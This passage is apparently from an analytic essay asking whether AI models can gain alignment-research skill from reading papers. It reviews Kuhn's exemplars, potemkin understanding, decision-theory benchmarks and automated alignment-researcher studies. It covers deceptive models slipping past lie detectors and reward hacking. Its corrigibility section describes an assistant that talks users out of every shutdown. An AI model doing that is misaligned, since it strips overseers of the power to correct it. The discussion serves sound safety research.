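Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought that scientists acquire this ability mainly from solved problems. His book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) made the word "paradigm" famous, but critics complained that he used it too loosely. In a 1969 postscript he separated two meanings, which *Overview & Questions on Thomas Kuhn's 1969 Postscript* sets out. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including beliefs, values and techniques. In the narrow sense, it is a concrete solution to a puzzle that scientists use as a model for solving others, in place of explicit rules. Kuhn called these solutions exemplars. According to Kindi, in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, the idea shifted attention from theories expressed in statements to what scientists do.

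One of Kuhn's examples is Newton's second law, F = ma. Physicists rarely use it in that form. For a falling stone they write mg = m(d²s/dt²), where *s* is the distance fallen, and for a pendulum on a string of length *l* they write mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²), where θ is the angle of the string. A student can't work out from F = ma alone which force belongs on the left or how to write the acceleration on the right. Students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but can't do the problems at the end. In Kuhn's account, they get past this by learning to see how a new problem resembles one they have already solved.

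If Kuhn is right, a model will gain little from a paper's definitions and perhaps a good deal from its worked cases. Textbooks print such cases, so they can be put in a model's context. But Kuhn also thought that students had to do the problems themselves, and that this gave them tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. Pretraining is more like doing problems than reading a document in context is, because the model has to predict each step of a solution and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights when a prediction is wrong. A model that reads the same solution in its context gets no such correction. This is a reasonable defence of P3, the premise that a document in context cannot form a research skill.

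One reply is that a model can attempt a problem before looking at the printed solution, then compare its attempt with the solution. Another is that Gemini gained a good deal from printed examples of Kalamang and of the invented derivatoid without any such practice, although translating a sentence takes less judgement than applying a contested concept.

### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can use the concepts they can define. They chose 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychology, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept and then had to decide whether an example fitted it, produce an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it fitted or stopped fitting.

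Mancoridis and colleagues found that models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models misclassified about 28% of the examples, where guessing would get 50% wrong, and failed about 40% of the generating and editing tasks. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When completing such a poem, whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great, and argue that no human would give this combination of answers.

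*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the researchers didn't test any humans. Students often memorise definitions for exams without being able to use them, so the gap in people may be smaller than in models but is unlikely to be zero. The post also criticises the researchers for doubling the error rates. They did this for classification so that guessing would score 1, which turned an error rate of about 28% into 0.55. But the post also halves the figures for generating and editing, which had not been doubled, and this makes the models look better than they were. The psychology examples came from 40 Reddit posts by people wondering whether they were overreacting, and a model could reasonably disagree with the experts about some of them.

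A further test measured whether each model's answers were consistent. The model produced either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate session. GPT-4o was inconsistent about 32% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, was inconsistent only about 2% of the time. It still failed 39% of the generating tasks and 52% of the editing tasks, so a model can be consistent about a concept and still use it badly.

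Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, interpret the rhyming failure differently. People who can explain a task well can usually also do it and find mistakes in it, so a good explanation is decent evidence of the other two abilities. In a language model, a separate mechanism may support each ability. When Claude adds 36 and 59, for example, one mechanism estimates the answer at about 92 and another computes the last digit, 5, which together give 95. Asked how it did the sum, Claude describes the school method of adding the ones and carrying, which is correct but isn't the method it used.

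On this view, GPT-4o may have understood rhyme, but that understanding didn't control what it wrote. Queloz and Beckmann cite a 2025 experiment by Rai and colleagues on balancing brackets, in which unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly describes models' understanding as real but uneven. If GPT-4o did understand rhyme but failed to apply it, an instruction in the context to check every rhyme after writing might be enough to fix the poem, much as listing the requirements first helped GPT-5.1 to meet them.

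The results fit poorly with the insufficiency argument. Sonnets and sunk costs are common topics in ordinary text, so these models had trained on many instances and still could not use the concepts reliably. P2, the premise that research skills form through training on many instances, may be true, but such training evidently does not guarantee the skill. The study provides less evidence on P3, because the definitions came from the models' training, not from a document.

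### Words defined only in the prompt

In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) tested models on definitions they could get only from their context. He generated 500 puzzles about family relationships and wrote each in two ways. In one version, for example, Julia and Ben are siblings, Ben is a parent of Eric, and the model has to say how Julia is related to Eric. In the other, the prompt explains that wug(x, y) means x and y are siblings and nuk(x, y) means x is a parent of y, and then gives the facts as wug(Julia, Ben) and nuk(Ben, Eric). The correct answer to both versions is that Julia is Eric's aunt.

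| Model | Ordinary words, immediate answer | Invented words, immediate answer | Ordinary words, time to reason | Invented words, time to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% |

When the models had to answer immediately, all four did worse with the invented words. In one puzzle, Adam is married to Kevin and Iris is Kevin's parent, which makes Adam her son-in-law. All four models got this right in ordinary words. With invented words, three answered "husband", which is Adam's relation to Kevin, not to Iris. When the models could first reason for up to 512 tokens, the difference almost disappeared. A limit of 32 tokens did not help, perhaps because it cut the models off partway.

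The figures for Qwen3.8-27B overstate the problem. Nearly half its answers to the puzzles with invented words were outside the permitted list of relationships, and some of those were sensible words such as "grandchild". In a follow-up experiment, showing models the list greatly narrowed the gap, and reversed it for Qwen3.8-27B.

So a word defined in the text is harder for a model to use than a familiar one, but a model that has time to work with the definition can largely make up the difference. This counts against a strong reading of P3 but doesn't refute the premise, because "wug" is only a new name for siblings, a concept every model already has. An alignment term usually combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, and its boundaries may be unclear even to the people who use it.

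### New cases in decision theory

Decision theory, the study of how to choose well, is a better match for alignment's conceptual work. One of its standard puzzles is Newcomb's problem. A predictor offers you a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and you may take both or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Under evidential decision theory, the best choice is the one you would be most pleased to learn you had made. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking only the closed box yields $900,000 on average and taking both yields $101,000, so the best choice is to take only the closed box.

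A student might memorise this as "evidential decision theorists take one box". But if the predictor is right only 50.01% of the time, taking the closed box alone has an expected value of $500,100 and taking both has an expected value of $500,900, so the same theory recommends taking both. A student who has only memorised the slogan will get this case wrong, because working it out requires understanding why the theory gave its first answer.

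DTBench, mostly written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld, has 407 mostly original questions with definite answers about situations like this, in which someone predicts an agent's behaviour or the agent deals with copies of itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the score for random guessing at 40%. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 gets 98% right, far more than the 2025 results on rhyme schemes and sunk costs would suggest. Because the literature on agents that face copies of themselves is small, this score is evidence against the conclusion that a small literature must leave a model weak. It doesn't show whether the models learned these concepts from that literature or worked them out from general mathematics and philosophy.

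Models do less well at judging arguments. Cooper and colleagues collected 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts on topics such as decision theory, philosophy and AI risk. One researcher rated nearly all the arguments, and others rated some. A model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Because the experts do not agree perfectly, the best achievable score is about 85.

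The overall index gives this test a weight of 60%, and DTBench 20%. The other 20% is for logical consistency, such as never rating "A and B" as more probable than A. Opus 5 led in August 2026 with 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues expected models to approach the ceiling for judging arguments in about a year.

They also put the rubric and three rated arguments against a position in a model's context, and the model rated a fourth argument fairly accurately. The examples may have worked better here than they did for research proposals because experts agree much more about whether an argument is good than about whether a project is worth doing.

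### A borderline case of corrigibility

Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it. Suppose a model has a paper in its context that calls a system corrigible if it "complies when its users correct it or shut it down, and does nothing to prevent them". In the paper's three examples, a robot that disables its off switch is not corrigible, nor is a program that copies itself to another computer to escape deletion, but an assistant that objects and then shuts down is. Many published definitions explicitly rule out manipulation, but this one does not.

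The model now has to assess an assistant that always shuts down on command. But whenever its users discuss turning it off, it very skillfully persuades them not to.

A model can get some answers from the text alone. The assistant meets the first half of the definition because it complies with every command, and it has not touched its switch or copied itself. A model that quoted the definition and reported these facts would be correct, but it would not have answered the question of whether persuading people counts as preventing them.

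The examples could even mislead the AI. On the surface, the new case looks most like the assistant that objects and then complies, because both involve arguing against a shutdown without resisting it. Kuhn's students face the same difficulty, since they have to learn which similarities matter as well as which problems look alike.

To see the difference, the model has to reason about the purpose of corrigibility. People want a system to be corrigible so that they can step in if its goals or beliefs are wrong in ways it cannot detect. An assistant that talks its users out of every shutdown removes that protection even though the off switch still works, which suggests that the assistant is not corrigible.

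But not all persuasion is like this. If the assistant is controlling a ventilator and warns that switching it off now would kill a patient, it gives its users a reason they would want to know. Someone who understands the concept well would look for facts that distinguish the two kinds of persuasion. Does the assistant mention the reasons for a shutdown as readily as those against? Would it argue as hard if the users were about to switch off a different system? Would the users still be persuaded if they knew how the assistant had chosen its arguments?

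The concept also affects measurement. Suppose the users had good reason to shut the assistant down on 50 occasions. It talked them out of it 48 times and obeyed the two commands they gave. A report might call it perfectly corrigible because it obeyed 100% of commands, even though only 4% of the shutdowns that should have happened did. A fluent reader would object and ask how many shutdowns the users had considered. The same reader would see that a pocket calculator is not corrigible in any useful sense, because it has no way to resist correction.

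A model could get some of this from a better document. If the introduction explains what corrigibility is for, the verdict on the persuasive assistant follows from the text, and Pashby's results suggest that a model with time to reason can often make such inferences. Another example of a system that flatters its users into leaving it running would show which similarity matters.

A model could also get it from another field. Courts set aside wills that people signed willingly but under undue influence, and doctors do not accept consent obtained by leaving out the risks. A model that has learned those concepts has already learned that a choice can appear free without being free. This counts against P4, the premise that the skills alignment needs do not carry over from other fields. An experiment could separate these sources by giving models the definition alone, the definition with its purpose,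 or the definition with a closer example. It would need an invented word in place of "corrigible", since current models' training data already covers corrigibility.

### Questions nobody has asked

In the persuasive assistant example, the question was given. In problem framing, a researcher starts from a vague worry and has to find the question. Neither training documents nor documents in the context can state a question that nobody has asked, so its absence is no reason to expect more from training than from reading. Documents can contain examples of how people arrived at earlier questions, and a model can encounter those in training or in its context.

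Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a demanding test of this ability: train a model only on text from before 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest similar tests with later inventions, such as the helicopter Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Turing's 1936 account of a universal computing machine.

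Einstein published the central idea in 1907: a person in a closed lift cannot tell whether gravity or acceleration is pressing them to the floor. In 1911 he published a paper on how gravity bends light. A full library up to 1911 would therefore contain much of his framing of the problem, and the model would mainly have to solve it. A cut-off at the end of 1906 would better test whether a model could frame the problem itself.

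Nobody has passed either version. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* based on a report in *Nature*, describes the closest attempt. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then gave it the thought experiment with the lift and observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It usually failed, imitating the language of old physics books without connecting the observations.

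This is weak evidence about what models in general can do. Machina Mirabilis may have failed only because it was too small. Even talkie, the largest historical model Levine and colleagues knew of, is small by current standards. Hla also did part of the framing by choosing the observations, so the model did not have to decide which of the thousands of facts known to physicists in 1900 needed a new explanation.

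*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes another kind of test, in which researchers invent artificial worlds with hidden laws and see whether a model can find them. In a similar test, Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the potemkin study, and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model found patterns that fitted each system, but it came up with a different, wrong law for each one. Here too, the researchers had chosen the question for the model.

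In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that the failure is built into language models. He distinguishes three kinds of inference: deduction draws consequences from premises, induction generalises from many observations, and abduction proposes a new explanation. He accepts that a current model could plausibly deduce the consequences of general relativity if given Einstein's premises. But Einstein had too few observations to reach those premises by induction, and he could not deduce them from earlier ones. Zahavy concludes that a language model cannot make this abductive step, and suggests that models which simulate the physical world might be able to.

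Zahavy's argument depends on one historical case, and a person reading physics in 1907 also relied mostly on text, along with a lifetime of feeling gravity. If the argument is right, training a language model on more physics papers would fail as surely as giving it the papers to read.

### Problems that people had posed

AI's record in mathematics is far stronger. In May 2026, an AI system disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. According to 张, Mullainathan calls this real conceptual progress because the system introduced small new abstractions rather than only searching through possibilities. He adds that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature and made no leap comparable to Einstein's.

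Erdős had framed the problem. His conjecture gave the system an exact statement to prove or disprove and a clear way to tell when it had succeeded. Eighty years of interest from other mathematicians also showed that the answer would matter. The historian Benjamin Breen found the same pattern when he tried new models on unsolved historical problems. He concluded in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026) that they do best when experts have already identified the problems and a proposed answer can clearly be proved or disproved. Anthropic (2026) describes a physics result in which people likewise found the problem and a model simplified and generalised the formula.

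Hassabis makes the same distinction. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he contrasts proving existing conjectures with inventing new ones, and asks whether a system that plays Go at world-champion level could have invented the game.

Solving problems and framing them overlap. A long proof requires many smaller questions that the original problem does not mention, such as whether a simpler statement would be enough or whether a hard object behaves like a familiar one. A system that introduces a useful abstraction in the middle of a proof has framed a problem for itself, and it can use the larger goal to judge whether the effort was worthwhile. Finding a good question without such a goal to test it against is harder, and also takes research taste. A simple program could print a million new questions about prime numbers, but nearly all of them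 would be worthless.

### Finding a question between two papers

Some unasked questions follow from documents even though none of the documents states them. Suppose that some of the fifty papers on lie detectors define deception as producing a statement that the model represents as false, and others define it as trying to give someone a false belief. A reader can set the two definitions against each other:

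| | The model is trying to mislead | The model isn't trying to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| It represents its statement as false | An ordinary lie | A line of dialogue in a story |
| It represents its statement as true | A misleading selection of facts | An honest answer |

The next step is to mark which boxes the papers' experiments cover. If every experiment compares ordinary lies with honest answers, the detectors might be responding to falsehood or to the attempt to mislead, and no one can tell which from the published results. A team can now test whether a detector responds when a model misleads people using only true statements, where before it had only a vague worry that detectors might miss something.

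A model could follow this procedure from a short written instruction and fill in the table from the papers. It would still need to understand the concept well enough to recognise that a misleading selection of facts belongs in the table, even when none of the papers mentions one. It would also have to judge which empty box matters. A detector that misses a misleading selection of facts could let a dangerous model through, which is more serious than the nuisance of a detector that reacts to fictional dialogue.

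Comparing definitions works because other people have already written both of them down. Einstein had no rival account of gravity to compare with Newton's. Physicists had long known that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on, but most thought this needed no explanation. Einstein saw it as a clue about gravity, and comparing definitions would not have led him to see it that way.

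## What alignment research asks of a model that reads its literature

P4 is the premise that the skills alignment research needs do not carry over from training on other fields. Much alignment research is ordinary machine learning with an unusual goal, so the skills a model gains from training on plenty of machine learning should carry over to it. P4 is more plausible for the parts of alignment research that are closer to philosophy, where even experts struggle to tell good work from bad.

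### Questions that experiments can and cannot settle

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In the simplest cases, they can look at a number, such as how often a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. What he calls empirical alignment research also requires interpretation, as biology and physics do, but researchers can test rival interpretations with more experiments. In interpretability, for example, a researcher who thinks that one part of a network makes the model refuse dangerous requests can switch that part off and see whether the model still refuses.

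Conceptual alignment research addresses questions that neither experiments nor proofs can settle by the time someone has to rely on the answers, so people can only reason and argue about them. One of Carlsmith's examples is a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues to supervise advanced AI through debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which has the better case. They hope that people will spot a bad answer more easily when an opponent points out the flaw. Language models could not argue well enough in 2018 to test this properly, so readers had to judge the proposal by reasoning about it. Researchers can now run such debates, which makes part of the question empirical. Relativity was very abstract but not conceptual in this sense, because it made predictions that people could check.

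The fifty papers on lie detectors raise both empirical and conceptual questions. A team can test whether a detector trained on scripted lies also catches unscripted ones. To know which experiments are worth running, the team also has to decide whether a misleading selection of true facts should count as deception, a question no experiment can settle.

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging empirical science and a much weaker one in philosophy, politics and forecasts of the distant future, where disagreements persist. He also expects companies to put great effort into automating other sciences, and expects much of what they learn to help with empirical alignment research. If he is right, P4 is probably false for empirical alignment research.

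Researchers disagree about how much conceptual work matters. Carlsmith has met people who think it is almost the only kind worth doing and others who think it is irrelevant. He thinks building a safe superintelligence will take a lot of it, but building an AI as good at alignment research as the best human experts may not. If he is right, a model could be very useful even if P4 holds for conceptual work.

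### Tasks on which people misjudge the answer

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, look at individual tasks instead of whole areas of research. They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, as proving a theorem does, and fuzzy if it does not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. People agree on whether a photograph shows a bus, even though nobody can state exact rules for recognising one. The worrying tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Adding reviewers helps if their mistakes are random, but not if they all make the same one.

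Alignment research includes at least two important tasks of this kind. One is judging how far a test's results apply to the situations researchers care about. Researchers cannot safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests.

The other is combining evidence from studies that may share a flaw. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some reason to think a new model is not secretly pursuing its own aims. Suppose a team starts with even odds, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the team can be 99.9% confident that the model is safe. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how models behave, they may provide little more evidence than one paper. The odds would then be about 2 to 1, and the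 team should be only 67% confident. A model could have all ten papers in its context and still get this wrong, because the papers may not mention the assumption they share.

Other sciences have made similar mistakes and recovered. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 work led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot count on such a correction, because a developer who wrongly believes a system is safe may release it before anyone finds the error. A researcher at the same organisation, the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the problem to drug testing in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. A new drug can be tested safely in a dish, but the result may not predict what happens in a person,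 and the more informative test of giving it to a patient may kill them. Work on making AI more capable has safer tests, because a good idea eventually shows up in benchmark scores or profits.

This is a better defence of P4 than the immaturity of the field. In physics, a researcher can publish a bold interpretation and let later experiments correct it. A model that learned this habit from physics papers might apply it in a safety assessment, where it could be dangerous. But the argument is mainly about future systems, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. A model can also learn from fields where failure can do serious harm, such as aviation and nuclear engineering, where engineers write at length about combining uncertain evidence.

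### Where researchers say models help

Researchers' reports fit this division fairly well. In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), Abram Demski, who works on mathematical theories of agency, reported that earlier versions of Claude and GPT-4 were useful for programming, because Demski could keep pointing out problems until the code worked. On technical alignment questions, the models produced "garbage", mostly agreeing and repeating Demski's points.

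Demski considered whether the models had seen less mathematical philosophy than code in training, and thought this might matter but was not sure. Both kinds of work turn ordinary language into a formal system. Demski also noted that beginners get more from these models than experts do, so the contrast might show only that Demski knew more about alignment than about programming.

One reader replied that a lack of training data caused the problem, and that a chatbot that retrieved alignment articles partly solved it. Someone familiar with the chatbot, which then ran on GPT-3.5, expected it to be useful at first mainly for finding existing knowledge. P3, the premise that documents in context cannot form a research skill, would predict this, but nobody in the discussion reported a test.

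Reports from 2026 show a large improvement in coding and less in theory. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026), a researcher describes models as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts relevant to a problem and occasionally combining several into a long but conceptually simple proof. The researcher found them "almost always useless" for anything new, but said coding help had recently begun to speed up the team's work dramatically. The team was still testing the latest models and had so far found them better mainly at things earlier models already did fairly well.

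These are impressions from a few people, and other theorists have got more out of the models. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a post from October on how a person's present and future selves can work against each other, credits AI with substantial help in developing its mathematics. But alignment theorists usually have no ready-made conjecture like Erdős's to start from, and must find a mathematical statement that captures a vague worry. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that finding this statement and choosing a research direction are now the main bottlenecks. According to Africa, AI can suggest ways to formalise a worry but cannot yet judge which one captures it, and this was unlikely to change within 18 months of March 2026.

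### Ten failures and five automated researchers

The most detailed evidence on empirical work comes from an August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents a known failure in a small model and asked them to find a way to train it out. At the start of each run, four agents searched the web for earlier work and wrote a shared survey. It covered general safety methods, methods for the particular failure, its causes and how to measure it, and recent related research. Entries gave the idea behind a method, when it would and would not help, and the steps and settings needed to reproduce it, so the automated researchers had procedures to read as well as findings.

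Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the failure in parallel, repeating the same cycle for up to 48 hours:

1. Read the survey and the scores of all the methods tried so far, search the web again, and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper describing the method, before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to another model, which rejects it if it uses test data or copies answers from a stronger AI.
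4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes.
5. Send it to a separate program for scoring, and post the result where the other four can read it.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, which Chen and colleagues call the headroom closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of its headroom. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root. A method that closed 0.8, 0.5 and 0.02 of the headroom on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 0.44 but a geometric mean of 0.2. A method that left even one benchmark unimproved would score zero, so the agents could not do well by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

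Chen and colleagues report these results for the best method on each failure:

| Failure | What the small model did wrong | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploited a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stated what it knew to be false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeyed instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complied with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
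| Social bias | Let a person's group affect what it wrote | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealed or used personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Took harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Made claims its source did not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gave in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

The top method for each failure also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains held up on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in most conversations where another AI invented new situations to provoke the failure. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It raised that version's score on a safety audit to 65%, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

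For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. All of them had published on at least one of the ten, and they could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours.

The contest favored the agents, because the people could not see a result and try again. The agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts on each failure, so some of their lead is luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved every benchmark without harming the model's general abilities, but a person might well have fixed those problems after one trial run. For deception, the best human idea was much the same as the agents' best method, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure.

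An earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), let people iterate on a task in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's imperfect answers. Two researchers spent seven days refining existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance lost to the weaker model's errors. Teams of Claude agents then recovered 97% in five days, though they worked 800 hours in total. Experience alone is therefore unlikely to let researchers outperform agents that can run far more experiments on such a task.

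Chen and colleagues also gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from, and these runs got similar results to 30 that chose their own direction. All 60 runs had the survey, which may already have given the agents whatever the human ideas could have added.

These results count against P4 for empirical work. Proposing a training method, reading the scores and adjusting the method is routine machine learning work, and the agents did it well on alignment problems. But Opus 4.8 had probably trained on many alignment papers too, so the study cannot show how much of the skill came from other fields.

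### What the reading contributed

Chen and colleagues tried to measure the survey's contribution by removing parts of the system. They did this only for sycophancy, and compared the best score among the first 150 methods:

| What the agents had | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.3% |
| Everything except one another's results | 17.1% |
| A survey written in advance, but no internet | 29.4% |
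| Neither survey nor internet | 20.7% |

Among agents without internet access, removing the survey cut the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. Agents with a survey scored higher without internet access than with it. However, each score in the table comes from a single run, and repeating a run changed the score by more than the differences between rows. The results suggest that reading helped but do not establish it.

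Even if the 8.7 points were real, the agents would still have achieved 70% of the better score without any papers, using what Opus 4.8 had learned in training and the results of their own experiments. A model that had never trained on alignment research might lose much more without the survey, or might be unable to use it. The experiment can't show which, because it varied what the agents read but not what they had trained on.

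The survey may also have narrowed the search. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods had the small model generate answers that did not flatter the user and then trained it on those answers, following a well-known paper from 2023. On power seeking, 95% used a family of methods that train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this concentration to the dominant papers on each failure. But the agents could have got the same preference from training, and on two failures they changed methods midway when another began to score better.

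In two further runs, the agents could train a method only if an AI judge with web access found it surprising enough. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. The agents' benchmark scores did not fall. In the invented conversations, the new method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The rule was therefore enough to move the agents away from the standard papers, but not enough for them to identify which new ideas were worthwhile.

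People had already made the decisions that require the most judgement. They chose the ten failures, checked the benchmarks by hand and decided what would count as cheating. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the training made the model worse on the second. The agents had improved the score they were given, but it was a poor measure of whether they had fixed the problem.

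Even good benchmarks depend on how someone defined the behaviour they measure. In this study, deception meant stating something false under pressure. A model could score perfectly on that and still mislead people by selecting true facts. The conversations designed to catch deception would probably miss this too, because they were meant to provoke the same behaviour that the benchmarks measured. Someone would have to question the definition of deception to notice the gap, and that was not part of the agents' job.

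### Does skill in philosophy or mathematics carry over?

Conceptual work ought to suit a model that learns by reading, because a philosophical argument is mostly written down, along with the objections and replies. Someone building a laser, by contrast, needs to see where the capacitor goes. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) adds that people find it easier to judge an argument than its conclusion. They may never agree on whether utilitarianism is true, but they can agree that an objection to it is sensible and that a particular defence has not answered it. Judging is easier still when they can compare the argument with others on the same topic. If that is also true of models, a folder of papers could improve a model's judgement as well as supply facts.

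Philosophy also gives a model a lot of practice in drawing distinctions and finding counterexamples. By April 2025, Carlsmith already thought the leading models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. Fable 5's high score on decision theory also suggests philosophical ability. In the discussion under *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* (2026), a researcher who helped build a set of decision-theory questions reports that better instructions alone often improve models a lot on fairly narrow philosophical tasks. If instructions alone can bring out an ability, at least part of it must already be in the model's weights.

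The same researcher describes a case where a skill did not carry over. Two older versions of Claude sometimes reasoned about decision theory with statements like "because 0>1, it's better to take action A", although the researcher could not remember them making such mistakes elsewhere. This may have happened because the models had done almost all their mathematical practice on texts that never mentioned decision theory. The researcher thinks a few examples would fix this, because the model already has the skill and only needs to apply it in a new setting. This gives P4 some support, but if the examples also worked in context, the conclusion of the insufficiency argument would still fail.

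Researchers disagree about how far such transfer goes. The post argues that training on philosophy would probably improve messy reasoning in general, and cites models that improved at mathematics after training on logic puzzles. The researcher replies that, with some exceptions, people who train models usually find that practice on one type of task does not help much with others. One comparison is with Ainu, an endangered language of Japan. An ethics debate in Ainu takes mostly the same skills as one in English, but a model still has to learn Ainu. Alignment may be similar, in that most of the reasoning is familiar but the model has to learn a smaller part from the field's own work.

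Training in other fields might even make models worse at philosophy. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* asks whether the methods that improve models at mathematics and code are having this effect, and suggests that a version saved partway through training might be best at philosophy. A developer could check this by testing the saved versions.

The larger difficulty is that alignment theory has no settled standards of its own. *Agent foundations* tries to explain why the theory of goal-directed systems is neither mathematics nor science in the usual sense. A mathematician can prove theorems from axioms that describe nothing real, and a scientist can test a theory against observations. A theorist of future AI may prove something about an idealised agent and then have to argue that systems that do not exist yet will resemble it. Skill in mathematics will help a model check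 the proof, but it will not help much in judging whether real systems will resemble the idealised agent.

Alignment researchers disagree about basic matters, so a model that reads their papers will find several incompatible views of what good work looks like. Much of what might help it choose is research taste that nobody has written down. A human newcomer has the same problem but can ask colleagues which arguments they stopped believing and why.

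### Too little literature or too little feedback

Carlsmith counts two things as scarce data: examples of good alignment research, and experts who can tell a model whether its work is good. The insufficiency argument is only about the examples. If the shortage of experts is the real problem, a much larger literature would not solve it.

If the field had produced ten times as many conceptual papers, with the same disagreements and just as few ways of settling them, a model trained on them would see more concepts, objections and styles of argument, and would probably become more fluent. It would still have no way to learn which arguments were correct, and might mainly get better at writing papers that look right to people in the field. Bowkis and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for human approval has a similar effect, because the errors that survive are the ones reviewers tend to miss.

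In mathematics, a program can identify the one clever solution among an enormous number of attempts, so a developer can reward it. The decision-theory researcher points out that this does not work for philosophy. One attempt in a billion might contain an important new idea, but nobody could tell it from the confused ones. An automatic judge might reward the wrong attempt, and the model could then learn to fool the judge.

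The same distinction may explain part of Demski's experience. A bad argument about agency gets no feedback until an expert takes the time to answer it, whereas failing code produces an error message. In Chen and colleagues' table, the agents did worst when they could not see one another's results, even though they still had the survey and the internet. That could easily be chance, but it is what one would expect if seeing results helped more than reading.

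Some of the literature is itself feedback, though, including replies, reviews and failed replications. The Alignment Forum, for example, prints objections directly beneath the posts they answer. More text of that kind would help in a way that more unchallenged papers would not. It could go into a model's context as well as its training data, and so could comments on the model's own drafts. A shortage of feedback therefore limits both reading and training, as it does human researchers, and is no reason to prefer training.

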